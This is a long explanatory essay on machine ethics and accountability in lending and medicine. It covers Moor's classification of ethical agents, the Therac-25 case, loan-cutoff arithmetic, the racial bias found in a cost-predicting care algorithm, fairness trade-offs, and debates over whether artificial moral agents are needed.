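# Machine ethics in banking and medicine: whether algorithms without moral understanding can be held accountable

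## What machine ethics is and what makes a system critical

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how to make machines that take account of right and wrong in their own decisions. The philosophers and computer scientists who started the field mostly had robots in mind. Its main question now also arises in everyday decisions, because banks use software to help decide who gets a loan and health systems use it to select patients for extra care.

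A woman who runs a small shop applies to her bank for a loan, and the bank refuses after a program scores her application. A man with diabetes and a weak heart attends a clinic that offers its sickest patients a care programme with weekly calls from a nurse. A program ranks the clinic's patients, and he falls just below the cut-off. Both decisions may have been right. But it is also possible that she would have repaid the loan, and that he will end up in an emergency ward when the nurse's calls would have kept him out of it. Some philosophers and engineers conclude that programs with this much power over people need some notion of right and wrong. Others reply that a program that doesn't understand harm is an object, however clever, and that the bank and the clinic must answer for what it does. The question is whether anyone can hold an algorithm accountable when it has no moral understanding,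 meaning that it doesn't grasp why something is right or wrong well enough to explain it and judge a new case.

### Critical systems and the software inside them

A critical system is one whose failure or misuse can seriously harm people's lives, health or livelihood. Engineers have long used a narrower term, "safety-critical", for systems such as aircraft controls, whose failure can kill people. The broader definition includes harm to livelihood, so it can also apply to banking systems.

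Whether a system is critical depends on how its outputs affect people, not on the technique inside the software. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) lists the outputs of automated decision systems, which range from a restaurant recommendation to a declined credit card and a donor organ that goes to another patient. Much the same data analysis could produce all of them.

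In *Machine Ethics* (2011), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson propose a wider test, which is whether a human being could come to harm if the machine behaved in a certain way. Their example is a bank's cash machine, which has to keep money from the wrong person, limit the damage to customer and bank if that fails, protect the customer's privacy and still be easy to use. They apply the same test to a small robot that only sets and gives reminders. They object that in a demonstration video it lectures a woman about her medication while a relative watches over the internet, with no sign that she knows she is being watched. The test works well for noticing moral problems, but it is too wide to pick out the systems where most is at stake, which is why the definition above says "seriously". Where serious harm begins is a matter of judgement. A refused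 credit card matters little to someone who has three others, but the same lender's software may also turn down the loan that would have kept a shop open.

"Failure" also needs a broad definition, because software can do exactly what its programmers wrote and still go wrong. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor imagines a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It gives correct answers until 2000, then starts placing dates from 2000 onward before dates in the late twentieth century, even though its code hasn't changed.

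The kind of software behind the shopkeeper's refusal matters. It may have been a program that follows written rules. For example, someone at the bank may have decided that repayments above 40% of income mean a refusal, and a programmer wrote that into the code. An auditor can find the line and ask who chose the figure. Designers of such software can often foresee everything it might do, as Anderson and Anderson say of the cash machine, which makes safeguards relatively simple to build.

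When a model is trained on data, nobody writes the rule. The bank supplies records of past loans, marked as repaid or not, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its scores fit those outcomes as closely as possible. People choose the records and the outcome to predict, and the procedure finds the pattern that connects them. Müller writes that the programmer does not really know which patterns such a system has used, and that the patterns change as new data and feedback come in. The first claim seems fair for large neural networks but too sweeping for the simplest models, such as a score that adds up a dozen weighted facts, which is easy to read. The second is too sweeping because some owners freeze their models after training.

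Language models that plan and act are newer than most of the literature on machine ethics. Developers connect a trained model that produces text to tools, such as a search of the bank's records or an email account, and run it in a loop. The model writes the next step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input before it writes another. A bank could instruct such a system in plain English to process the shopkeeper's application, and it might request her tax returns, compare them with her statements and draft the letter of refusal, without anyone having specified those steps in advance. The ethicist Wendell Wallach argued in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that any machine likely to meet circumstances its designers could not anticipate would need some explicit method of evaluating courses of action. These systems are more likely to meet such circumstances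 than the software of 2009 was.

The further a bank moves from written rules, the harder it becomes for any person there to say why it refused the loan.

### What the field studies, and where it came from

Anderson and Anderson define machine ethics as the attempt to give a machine ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas it meets, so that it behaves acceptably through its own decisions. In the clinic, the ranking program would itself weigh the man's need against fairness to everyone else on the list. They contrast this with the ethics of people who use machines, which treats the machine as a tool and always holds people responsible for using it properly. That ethics covers whether the clinic should rank its patients by computer at all, and whether it should tell them so. Müller makes a similar distinction between AI systems as objects, which people make and use, and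 AI systems as subjects, for which there might be an ethics of their own.

The definition of the field includes the word "whether" because some of its researchers have reservations about machines making ethical decisions. Anderson and Anderson favour machines that make such decisions, but think it unwise to let them act on their own in areas where ethicists disagree about what is right. They also report that several contributors to their volume are uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

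The phrase "machine ethics" goes back at least to 1987, when Mitchell Waldrop used it in *AI Magazine*, but the research field dates from a symposium that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held in autumn 2005. The two Andersons and Chris Armen chaired it (AAAI, 2005). AAAI's contents list has nineteen papers, including a robot design based on utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences), an attempt to mechanise the logic of obligation, a critique of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and the first version of Moor's classification of ethical machines.

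In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Bill Hibbard, whose full paper the organisers had rejected, complained that all but one of the papers on implementation relied on logic. The exception, by Marcello Guarini, trained a neural network on ethical examples. None of the papers considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Despite his grievance, Hibbard's complaint remains relevant because so much of the software that now affects people learns from data.

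Moor published the full version of his paper, "The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics", in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2006. In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Colin Allen argued that increasingly autonomous systems need some capacity for moral decisions. That same year, Wallach described the field as "a series of philosophical reflections peppered with a few experiments". More recently, *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke's (2025) doctoral thesis at Lund University, proposes a framework for artificial moral cognition based on the virtues.

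Wallach calls the machines he hopes for "artificial moral agents", by which he means machines whose choices are sensitive to the considerations that inform human moral choices. Other authors reserve the term for something much closer to a person.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Moor's classification remains the usual starting point. Its lowest category, the ethical impact agent, covers anything whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The robot jockeys that replaced children in Qatar's camel races also qualify. Calling the watch ethical in this sense implies nothing about its inner life, because the moral evaluation, according to *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, concerns the foreseeable consequences of its operation among people. The bank's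 scoring program and the clinic's ranking program are both clearly ethical impact agents.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's banking example is the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, checks that the funds are available and often limits how much a customer can withdraw in a day. Cockpit devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground or another aircraft are also implicit ethical agents. The designers did the moral thinking, and the machine has what Moor calls "designed reflexes". A machine can also be an implicit unethical agent, such as a computer that a virus has set up to send spam. A lending program would be an implicit ethical agent if its designers had made it cap every loan at what the applicant could afford to repay.

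An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles, applies them to many kinds of situation and reasonably resolves conflicts between them. Moor says that such a machine acts from ethics and not merely according to it. In 2006, as Anderson and Anderson report, he compared it to a chess program, which represents the position, identifies the legal moves and assesses them by how far they advance the goal of checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would similarly represent the situation, identify the possible actions and assess them by some ethical theory. To qualify, the clinic's program would have to represent need and fairness in some way and resolve conflicts between them.

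Moor reserves the term "full ethical agent" for beings that make ethical judgements and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about things). His main example is normal adult humans. He advises the field to aim for explicit agents because he considers full agents too ambitious a goal, at least for now, and implicit agents too limited.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only one of degree. He describes an explicit agent as one that has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them. When a user asks a language model whether the bank treated the shopkeeper fairly, it can produce an argument about fairness and adjust the argument as the facts change. Judged by its behaviour, it looks like an explicit agent, which Moor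 still called futuristic in 2007. If the definition requires the machine to hold principles and decide by them, it is much less clear whether a language model qualifies, because a model trained on human writing may reproduce the way people argue about fairness without using any principle of fairness when it acts.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. Philosophers usually use "moral agent" to mean a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does, which a cash machine cannot. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so that what they do to it matters for its own sake. The term is not medical, and the refused shopkeeper is as much a moral patient as the man at the clinic. A newborn child is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. On whether a machine could be a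 moral patient, Torrance (2005), in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, argued that talk of a machine's inherent rights makes no sense unless the machine is an organism and sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad to it.

### Causing, responsibility, accountability and liability

Asking who is responsible for a harm can mean asking who caused it, who deserves blame for it, who has to explain it or who has to pay for it. The well-known case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that gave radiation treatment to cancer patients, shows how these questions differ. The machine massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012).

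The machine caused the overdoses in the sense that the radiation came out of it. Errors in its software and the actions of its operators were also causes. Something without a mind can cause harm, as a falling roof tile can. For Moor, a robot that is not a full ethical agent would be responsible only in this sense, and we could call it "causally responsible" and then repair it.

Moral responsibility means being a fit subject of praise or blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts share three conditions: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could know and consider the possible consequences, and was free to act otherwise. One Therac-25 operator testified that she had got used to the machine's frequent cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so missed the sign that it was about to overdose a patient. She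 had some control over the outcome and could have stopped, but she knew too little about the danger, largely because of how other people had designed the machine. Inadequate testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability also contributed. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it is hard to blame any single person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. Somebody may still have been to blame, since many of those involved could have acted differently, but the machine itself meets at most the first condition, causal control.

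Accountability means having to explain and justify one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. It can begin before anyone has settled who is to blame. Hospitals and regulators could ask the manufacturer how it had tested the software and what it did when the first report of an overdose arrived, even if its engineers had all done their best. The encyclopedia lists inadequate investigation and follow-up of accident reports among the things that went wrong, so weak accountability probably contributed to the later overdoses.

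Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, with or without moral fault. Under product liability law, a court may order a manufacturer to compensate a patient's family because the product was defective, without finding that any engineer deserved blame. A programmer may also have been careless and deserve blame while the employer pays. Liability requires less of whoever bears it than any of the other notions except mere causation. Courts make companies pay even though companies have no feelings.

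People wrote the Therac-25's software, and the problem was how to divide the blame among them. A program that finds its own pattern in a clinic's records raises a different problem, because the people who trained it may not have known the pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control or intervene in what a machine does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. He called the result a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one had enough control or knowledge to deserve it.

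## Where moral choices enter a loan decision and a care programme

The people who trained the bank's scoring model may not know what pattern it found in the loan records. But people at the bank chose what the model predicts, which records it learned from, how much risk the bank accepts and whether anyone compares the results for different groups of applicants. Each choice favours some people's interests over others', even if everyone involved thinks of it as a technical or commercial decision.

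### What counts as a bad loan

A system's objective is the quantity its makers build or train it to predict or maximise. For a lending model the objective is usually default, which somebody has to define. In the credit data behind *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020), a person defaults by failing to pay a debt on at least one account for at least 90 days within a period of 18 to 24 months. By that definition, a shopkeeper who never misses a bank payment but falls 90 days behind on a store card has defaulted, while one who sells her van to keep up her instalments counts as a success. A bank that wanted to know whether its loans leave borrowers better off would need data on a different outcome, which it probably doesn't have. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for this kind of problem, in which a model built to predict the outcomes on record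 only partly reflects what people care about.

The records are also incomplete, because a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends to her. If its loan officers used to turn away most applicants from one part of town, its files contain little evidence about how such people repay, a problem that researchers call selective labels. The bank can assume that they resemble the applicants it accepted, or it can lend to some of them to find out, and absorb the losses. It can use statistics to work out how many trial loans it would need, but whether it owes anyone such a loan is a moral question.

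### Working out the cutoff

A lender can't use a score to decide on a loan until someone sets a cutoff. Suppose the bank gains g if a borrower repays and loses l if she defaults, and the probability of default is p. Its expected profit is (1 − p)g − pl, which is positive when p is below g/(g + l). The loss is normally much larger than the gain, because the bank can lose the money it lent as well as the interest. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a simple version of this rule, in which the gain is the interest and the loss is the whole loan.

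In an invented example, the bank makes $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $2,700 on one that she doesn't, so its cutoff for the probability of default is 300/3,000, or 10%. The shopkeeper's probability of default is 15%. The bank would lose $150 on average by lending to her, so it refuses.

The loan also matters to her. Suppose it is worth $600 to her if she repays, and a default would cost her $900 in fees and damaged credit. If the bank adds her gains and losses to its own, the cutoff rises to 900/4,500, or 20%, and she gets the loan. But if a default would cost her $6,300, perhaps because she would lose the van and equipment she offered as security, the cutoff falls to 900/9,900, or about 9%, and the bank refuses her again.

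| What the bank counts | Gain if she repays | Loss if she defaults | Cutoff | Applicant at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit and loss | $300 | $2,700 | 10% | Refuse |
| Also her benefit of $600 and harm of $900 | $900 | $3,600 | 20% | Accept |
| Also her benefit of $600 and harm of $6,300 | $900 | $9,000 | 9% | Refuse |

The same model gives her a score of 15% in all three rows, but the two refusals have different justifications. When the bank counts only its own money, it refuses her a loan that would leave her $375 better off on average if a default cost her $900. When a default costs her $6,300, the loan would leave her $435 worse off on average, so refusing protects her as well as the bank.

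Those figures also give her a cutoff of her own, the default risk above which she loses on average by borrowing. It is 40% if a default costs her $900, and just under 9% if it costs her $6,300. In the second case, a bank that cares only about profit would lend to people with a risk between 9% and 10%, whom the loan harms on average. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, prove that under a mild assumption a lender that maximises profit never lowers a group's average credit score. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) describes their lender as cautious, with a cutoff that excludes some applicants who would benefit. That may be realistic for ordinary bank loans, but it is a riskier assumption for a lender that takes a borrower's home or tools as security, since such a lender can profit from loans that go badly for the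 borrower.

The middle row of the table also depends on a judgement that a dollar to the shopkeeper counts as much as a dollar to the bank. The bank could give her dollars less weight. If a default would cost her $900, she still gets the loan as long as each of her dollars counts for more than 40 cents of the bank's.

Somebody also has to set the $600 and $900 figures. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) suggests that banks work out such figures in discussion with experts and the people affected. In its lending example, an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses ends up in much the same situation as before. Liu and colleagues likewise assume that a refusal leaves the applicant's credit score unchanged, although they show how to drop that assumption. The idea that a refusal changes little seems reasonable for someone who wants a newer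 car, but it is badly wrong for a shopkeeper who will have to close without the loan, and $600 is far less than the loan is worth to her.

A bank that looks only at its profit is still making a moral choice, because it gives the borrower's gains and losses a weight of zero. There are arguments for the 10% cutoff. Applicants can usually judge their own interests, a competitor may take the customers whom one bank turns away, and a bank that keeps making loss-making loans will have less to lend. These may be good arguments, but they are moral ones, because they defend the zero weight as fair.

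Clinics face the same problem with less calculation to rely on. Hospitals use a score called LACE to estimate how likely a patient is to return soon after discharge, and they typically treat scores above 10 as high risk. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) reports mixed evidence for that cutoff. In a care programme with a fixed number of nurses, the cutoff depends largely on how many patients they can call, so a larger budget might make room for a patient who scored just below it.

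### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

The best-known case of an objective going wrong comes from programmes like his. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools then scored about 200 million people a year in the United States. Outside researchers seldom see how these products work, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and data on the patients' later health.

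The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. From these it predicted the patient's total medical costs for the following year. If the predicted costs were above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified the patient for the care programme. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

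Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia at any given score. But the two groups' costs were almost the same. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059.

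The program did well at predicting cost, which was the task its makers had set. Its scores were roughly calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, but they were not calibrated for illness. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attributed this to barriers such as transport and work commitments, and to the way the health system had treated Black patients, including their reduced trust in it. Accurate cost predictions therefore tended to rank Black patients below equally sick White patients, even though race was not one of the program's inputs.

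To gauge how much the gap mattered, the researchers simulated a ranking without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure describes an idealised ranking that no one had built.

Changing the objective has a smaller effect, but one that is more useful to a designer. The researchers trained three models of their own that differed only in what they predicted, then compared the 3% of patients each ranked highest. This group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Patients selected by predicted illness accounted for 14.8% of all active chronic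 conditions, against 10.5% for those selected by predicted total cost. But they accounted for less of total spending, 12.1% against 16.5%, so the change would be a disadvantage to an insurer that mainly wants to find its most expensive patients.

There were sensible reasons to predict cost. The care programmes existed partly to save money, cost data were easy to get, and an industry evaluation judged ten widely used programs by how well they predicted cost. Only a comparison with the patients' actual illnesses revealed the problem.

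The doctors who reviewed the referrals corrected little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients with similar scores at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the result. Together they tried a new objective combining predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. The hospital records are more than ten years old, so the figures can't be used to judge the products on sale today.

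Later researchers have mostly worked with synthetic records, which Obermeyer and colleagues released in place of the real ones to protect patients' privacy. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, kept future cost as the prediction target and changed the inputs. One model used all the available information, and the other left out past spending and demographic facts. The first model predicted cost better, but at every programme size the second found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and enrolled more Black patients.

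Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used the commercial score to predict each patient's number of conditions. The predictions were right on average, at 1.35 conditions per patient against an actual 1.36, but they were 0.78 too low for the sickest third of the records, where Black patients were over-represented, and too high for everyone else. They also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. A model the researchers trained to predict illness reduced that gap to 0.13. Because both papers use synthetic versions of the original records, they show the mechanism better than they show how common the problem is. The manufacturer's own check is better evidence that the problem extended beyond one hospital.

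### Why one score cannot be fair in every way

Changing the objective doesn't settle how a system should treat different groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans, and the bank's model gives every applicant a default risk of either 5% or 20%. The scores are calibrated, so in each group 5% of the people with the lower score default and 20% of those with the higher score do. With its 10% cutoff, the bank lends only to people who score 5%. For the sake of the example, the table also shows whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

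| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 5%, accepted: repay / default | 760 / 40 | 380 / 20 |
| Score 20%, refused: would repay / would default | 160 / 40 | 480 / 120 |
| Default rate in the whole group | 8% | 14% |
| Refused, out of all who would repay | 160 of 920 (17%) | 480 of 860 (56%) |
| Accepted, out of all who would default | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |

Among applicants who would have repaid, the bank is more than three times as likely to refuse those in group B as those in group A. The group B applicants have a reasonable complaint, but the bank can truthfully reply that a score of 20% means the same risk in both groups and that it applied the same cutoff to everyone.

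A little algebra shows why the bank can't easily satisfy both. Let d be a group's default rate, c the share of its defaulters whom the bank refuses, and q the share of refused applicants who would default. The share of good payers whom the bank refuses is then

d/(1 − d) × (1 − q)/q × c.

In this example, calibration fixes q at 20% for both groups. If the bank also refuses the same share of defaulters in each group, c is the same too. Only d can then differ, and if it does, so does the share of good payers who are refused. That share is the same in both groups only if they have the same default rate or the model predicts perfectly, in which case the bank refuses no good payers.

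Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) established this conflict during a dispute over software that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The second paper compares average scores rather than refusals at a cutoff, which extends the result to scores with many levels. The same two exceptions apply, and neither is likely in lending.

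The bank could use a different cutoff for each group, although Liu and colleagues note that this may face legal challenges. To refuse good payers at the same rate in both groups, it would have to lend to about 410 of the 600 people in group B who score 20%, losing an average of $300 on each. Those borrowers would gain an average of $300 each if a default costs a borrower $900. If it costs $6,300, they would lose an average of $780 each, so a rule meant to protect group B would harm it.

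Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a more general model, which measures harm by the change in a group's average credit score. Requiring equal approval rates, or equal approval rates among people who would repay, can raise the disadvantaged group's average, lower it or leave it unchanged. These rules are less likely to do harm if the bank has been underestimating that group's ability to repay. The researchers suggest that the bank instead give up some profit to lend more to the disadvantaged group, while avoiding loans that are unlikely to benefit the borrower. That requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers, which few lenders are likely to have. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that popular fairness corrections in medicine can make outcomes worse for patients of every racial and ethnic group.

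The mathematics rules out some combinations of aims, but it doesn't settle whether a wrongful refusal matters more than a consistent score. Somebody has to decide that or accept the software's default. People at the bank can make the decision without the software having any notion of right and wrong. They can weigh the shopkeeper's losses against the bank's and enter 20% as the cutoff, and a program that only compares two numbers will then approve her loan. In Moor's terms, that program is at most an implicit ethical agent. This leaves open whether a machine should do any of the weighing itself, and whether a weight on a list could ever amount to a value.

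## The argument that such systems need a notion of right and wrong

People at the bank can weigh the shopkeeper's losses in advance because they know what kind of decision the lending program will face. The argument for moral reasoning inside a machine rests on decisions that nobody could prepare for. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some automated systems act in ways that help or harm people.
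2. They act too fast, too often or in too many different conditions for a person to check each decision.
3. Their designers can't foresee every situation in which they will act.
4. So these systems need some means of evaluating their own options morally.

Wallach, who developed the argument with Colin Allen, thought in 2009 that the computer systems most likely to harm a number of people were those that control power grids, financial networks and lethal weapons. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) gives eight authors' quite different reasons for the research. Two of them, Anderson and Anderson, start from the fact that engineers are already building autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, even when nobody's life is at stake. Ben Byford thinks stock-market algorithms, like self-driving cars, handle too much data too quickly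 for a person to make a considered decision.

In a hypothetical example, a bank's trading program has to sell a large block of shares in one afternoon. To protect the price, its designers limit it to 10% of the shares that change hands in any minute. Then bad news breaks, investors rush to sell and trading volume rises tenfold. The limit lets the program sell ten times as fast into a falling market, which adds to the losses of everyone who holds the shares, including people saving for a pension. No employee could have approved each order, and the designers hadn't considered that high volume could itself be a danger.

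### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The obvious fix is to add another limit, such as stopping sales if the price falls by more than 5% in an hour. People would choose the figure, and the program would only compare two numbers. This satisfies a weak version of the conclusion, which is that designers must build the system to respect moral constraints. The strong version is that the system must itself represent moral considerations and weigh them against each other.

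Wallach and Allen's scale of moral machines helps to place the two versions. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) describes the scale's two dimensions: autonomy, which is roughly how far a machine works without direct human control, and ethical sensitivity, which is how far it responds to morally relevant facts. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has some ethical sensitivity but no autonomy, and Wallach and Allen call this operational morality because the designers did all the moral thinking. Functional morality requires "the capacity for assessing and responding to moral challenges". Their examples of functional morality include an autopilot, which has a lot of autonomy and little ethical sensitivity, and MedEthEx, a program for dilemmas in medical ethics that has little or no autonomy. The autopilot is an odd choice, since it's hard to see what moral challenge it assesses.

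The weak conclusion requires only operational morality, which the lending program has if people at the bank considered the borrower when they set its cutoff. The strong conclusion requires functional morality with a good deal of ethical sensitivity. According to Misselhorn, even that would not make the machine morally responsible for its actions, because responsibility requires free will and intentionality.

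The fact that a system affects people supports only the weak conclusion. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) point out that if any potential for harm were enough to require moral reasoning, and harm included the misuse of personal data, then every phone, fridge and kettle with an internet connection would need it. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defend artificial moral agents but agree that a toaster only needs to be safe.

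The speed and volume of automated decisions don't add much to the argument. Someone who can't check a decision when it happens may still be able to make it beforehand. Formosa and Ryan describe a simple self-driving car that, when it can't avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. They class it as an explicit ethical agent because it applies a utilitarian principle. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, would instead have designers build the law's answer to such dilemmas into the car, which would then only have to establish the facts, and the two cars might behave identically. As for volume, nobody could review every patient's score individually, but researchers found the racial bias in the care algorithm by examining thousands of scores together.

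Unforeseen situations are a better reason for the strong conclusion, because nobody can write a specific rule for a case that nobody has thought of. Designers can still write a general rule for surprises, which is to stop and ask a person. This works if the system can tell that a case is unusual, there is time to ask, and stopping does no serious harm. A lending program can put a strange application in a queue, but a self-driving car can't consult anyone in the middle of a crash. The strong conclusion therefore needs cases that are both unforeseen and urgent, and some reason to think that the machine would handle them better than a cautious default would. Anderson and Anderson believe that a machine whose whole behaviour follows from a learned ethical principle can act well in situations that nobody anticipated. They say they have observed this in their own projects, which is some evidence,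 though not independent evidence.

### Whether moral machines are inevitable

The argument also depends on the assumption that people will use these systems. Wallach says that engineers must either build some moral decision-making into autonomous systems or stop extending them to more activities. Those who call artificial moral agents inevitable assume that nobody will stop extending them. Misselhorn replies that we will need machines that can deal with the moral side of an area only if we use autonomous technology there, so we should first decide whether to use it. The philosopher Fabio Fossa, another of the eight, accepts that people could forbid automating such tasks but thinks it naive to expect them to decide on purely moral grounds. A machine that stopped whenever it faced a moral question would be less attractive to buyers.

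Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about more than safety and security, without real-time human input, so they are arguing against the strong conclusion. They argue that a machine can work in a morally charged situation without being given a moral role, just as a therapy dog can work in a care home without having to reason about ethics. Their main example is Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's speech and breathing to estimate the risk of a heart attack. The operator receives the estimate and decides what to do. Fossa objects that Corti proves little because it isn't autonomous. If an emergency service replaced its operators with software that sent ambulances by itself, the software would take over whatever moral judgement the operators had exercised.

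The hospital in the care-programme study used both arrangements. Its algorithm only advised doctors about some patients, much as Corti advises operators, but it automatically selected those with the highest scores. This gave the algorithm a moral role even though it had no moral reasoning. People seem to hand over such roles more casually than van Wynsberghe and Robbins suggest. But the remedy was for people to choose a better objective, so the case supports only the weak conclusion.

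### Whether safety is enough

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mainly argue that we need these machines only to be safe. Engineers and owners prevent harm by adding safety features, such as a sensor that stops a lift door from closing on people or a guard over a lawnmower's blades. They also limit where they use a machine, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. In their view, machine ethicists who want only to prevent harm should say that they are making safe robots. Calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them, which may help sales but is deceptive.

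Formosa and Ryan reply with cases in which a safe machine falls short. A robot that only avoids causing harm won't pull anyone out of a river. A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine has to choose whose safety comes first. When a patient refuses her medicine, keeping her safe conflicts with respecting her decision. Formosa and Ryan would use moral machines in such cases only if passing the choice to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Fossa adds the case of a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, but whose robot carer keeps feeding her. Although the robot never hurts her and so counts as safe, many people would think she was being wronged.

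These cases show that safety isn't the only value at stake. This is even clearer in lending, where it's hard to say what a safe program would be. Refusing a loan may protect the bank but force a shop to close. However, the machine doesn't necessarily have to weigh these values itself. Hospitals can write triage rules before medicine runs short, and a designer can make a feeding robot stop when a competent patient refuses food. Rosas thinks a care robot can respond properly to a patient's needs with rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", because the programmers have already applied the moral principles. The hard part is then establishing the facts, such as whether the patient is competent and means what she says.

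In a paper with colleagues, Adam Poulsen proposes combining flexibility with fixed limits. In his example, an autonomous wheelchair lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, because her independence matters, but locks her out of the controls if she is about to hit someone. A bank could similarly let a program consider an applicant's circumstances within a fixed limit on what it may lend.

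Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also recommend restricting where unpredictable machines operate. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may not know its next move, but its moves can't hurt anyone. Formosa and Ryan answer that self-driving cars have to work among people. Robbins later suggested "enveloping" the cars in special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, much as a dishwasher encloses the dishes it washes. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside the zones would still face human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and that one car could break down in front of another even inside a zone. A bank can enclose a lending program quite easily by fixing the application form, the largest loan and the possible answers. It can also limit its trading program's orders, but it can't control how the rest of the market reacts to them.

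### Trust, misuse and better judgement

Some machine ethicists hope that people will trust machines more if the machines have moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people would be trusting the algorithm, its designer or the development process. They also find it inconsistent to justify moral machines by their unpredictability and then expect the public to trust them. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust is not an argument for either side. An autonomous weapon with ethical constraints might hold back if it detected a child, so it is harder to predict than an ordinary bomb, which explodes unless it malfunctions. Alan Winfield, who studies ethical robots experimentally, points out that nobody has tested the claim about trust in field trials. He would rather an elderly person could ask her care robot why it did something and get a plain answer, and a bank customer would probably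 want the same from her bank.

A related hope is that a moral machine would refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car with a fixed rule would leave her in danger, while a machine that could weigh that danger might let her drive. This is one of the better arguments for the strong conclusion, because the fixed rule does harm in a case its designers may not have considered. But the car would need information about the partner, and if it relied on her word, any drunk driver could make the same claim.

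Machines might also judge better than people because they don't get tired, angry or selfish. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that consistency is a benefit only if we know the right answers, and moral philosophers still disagree about those. The care algorithm, for example, was consistently biased.

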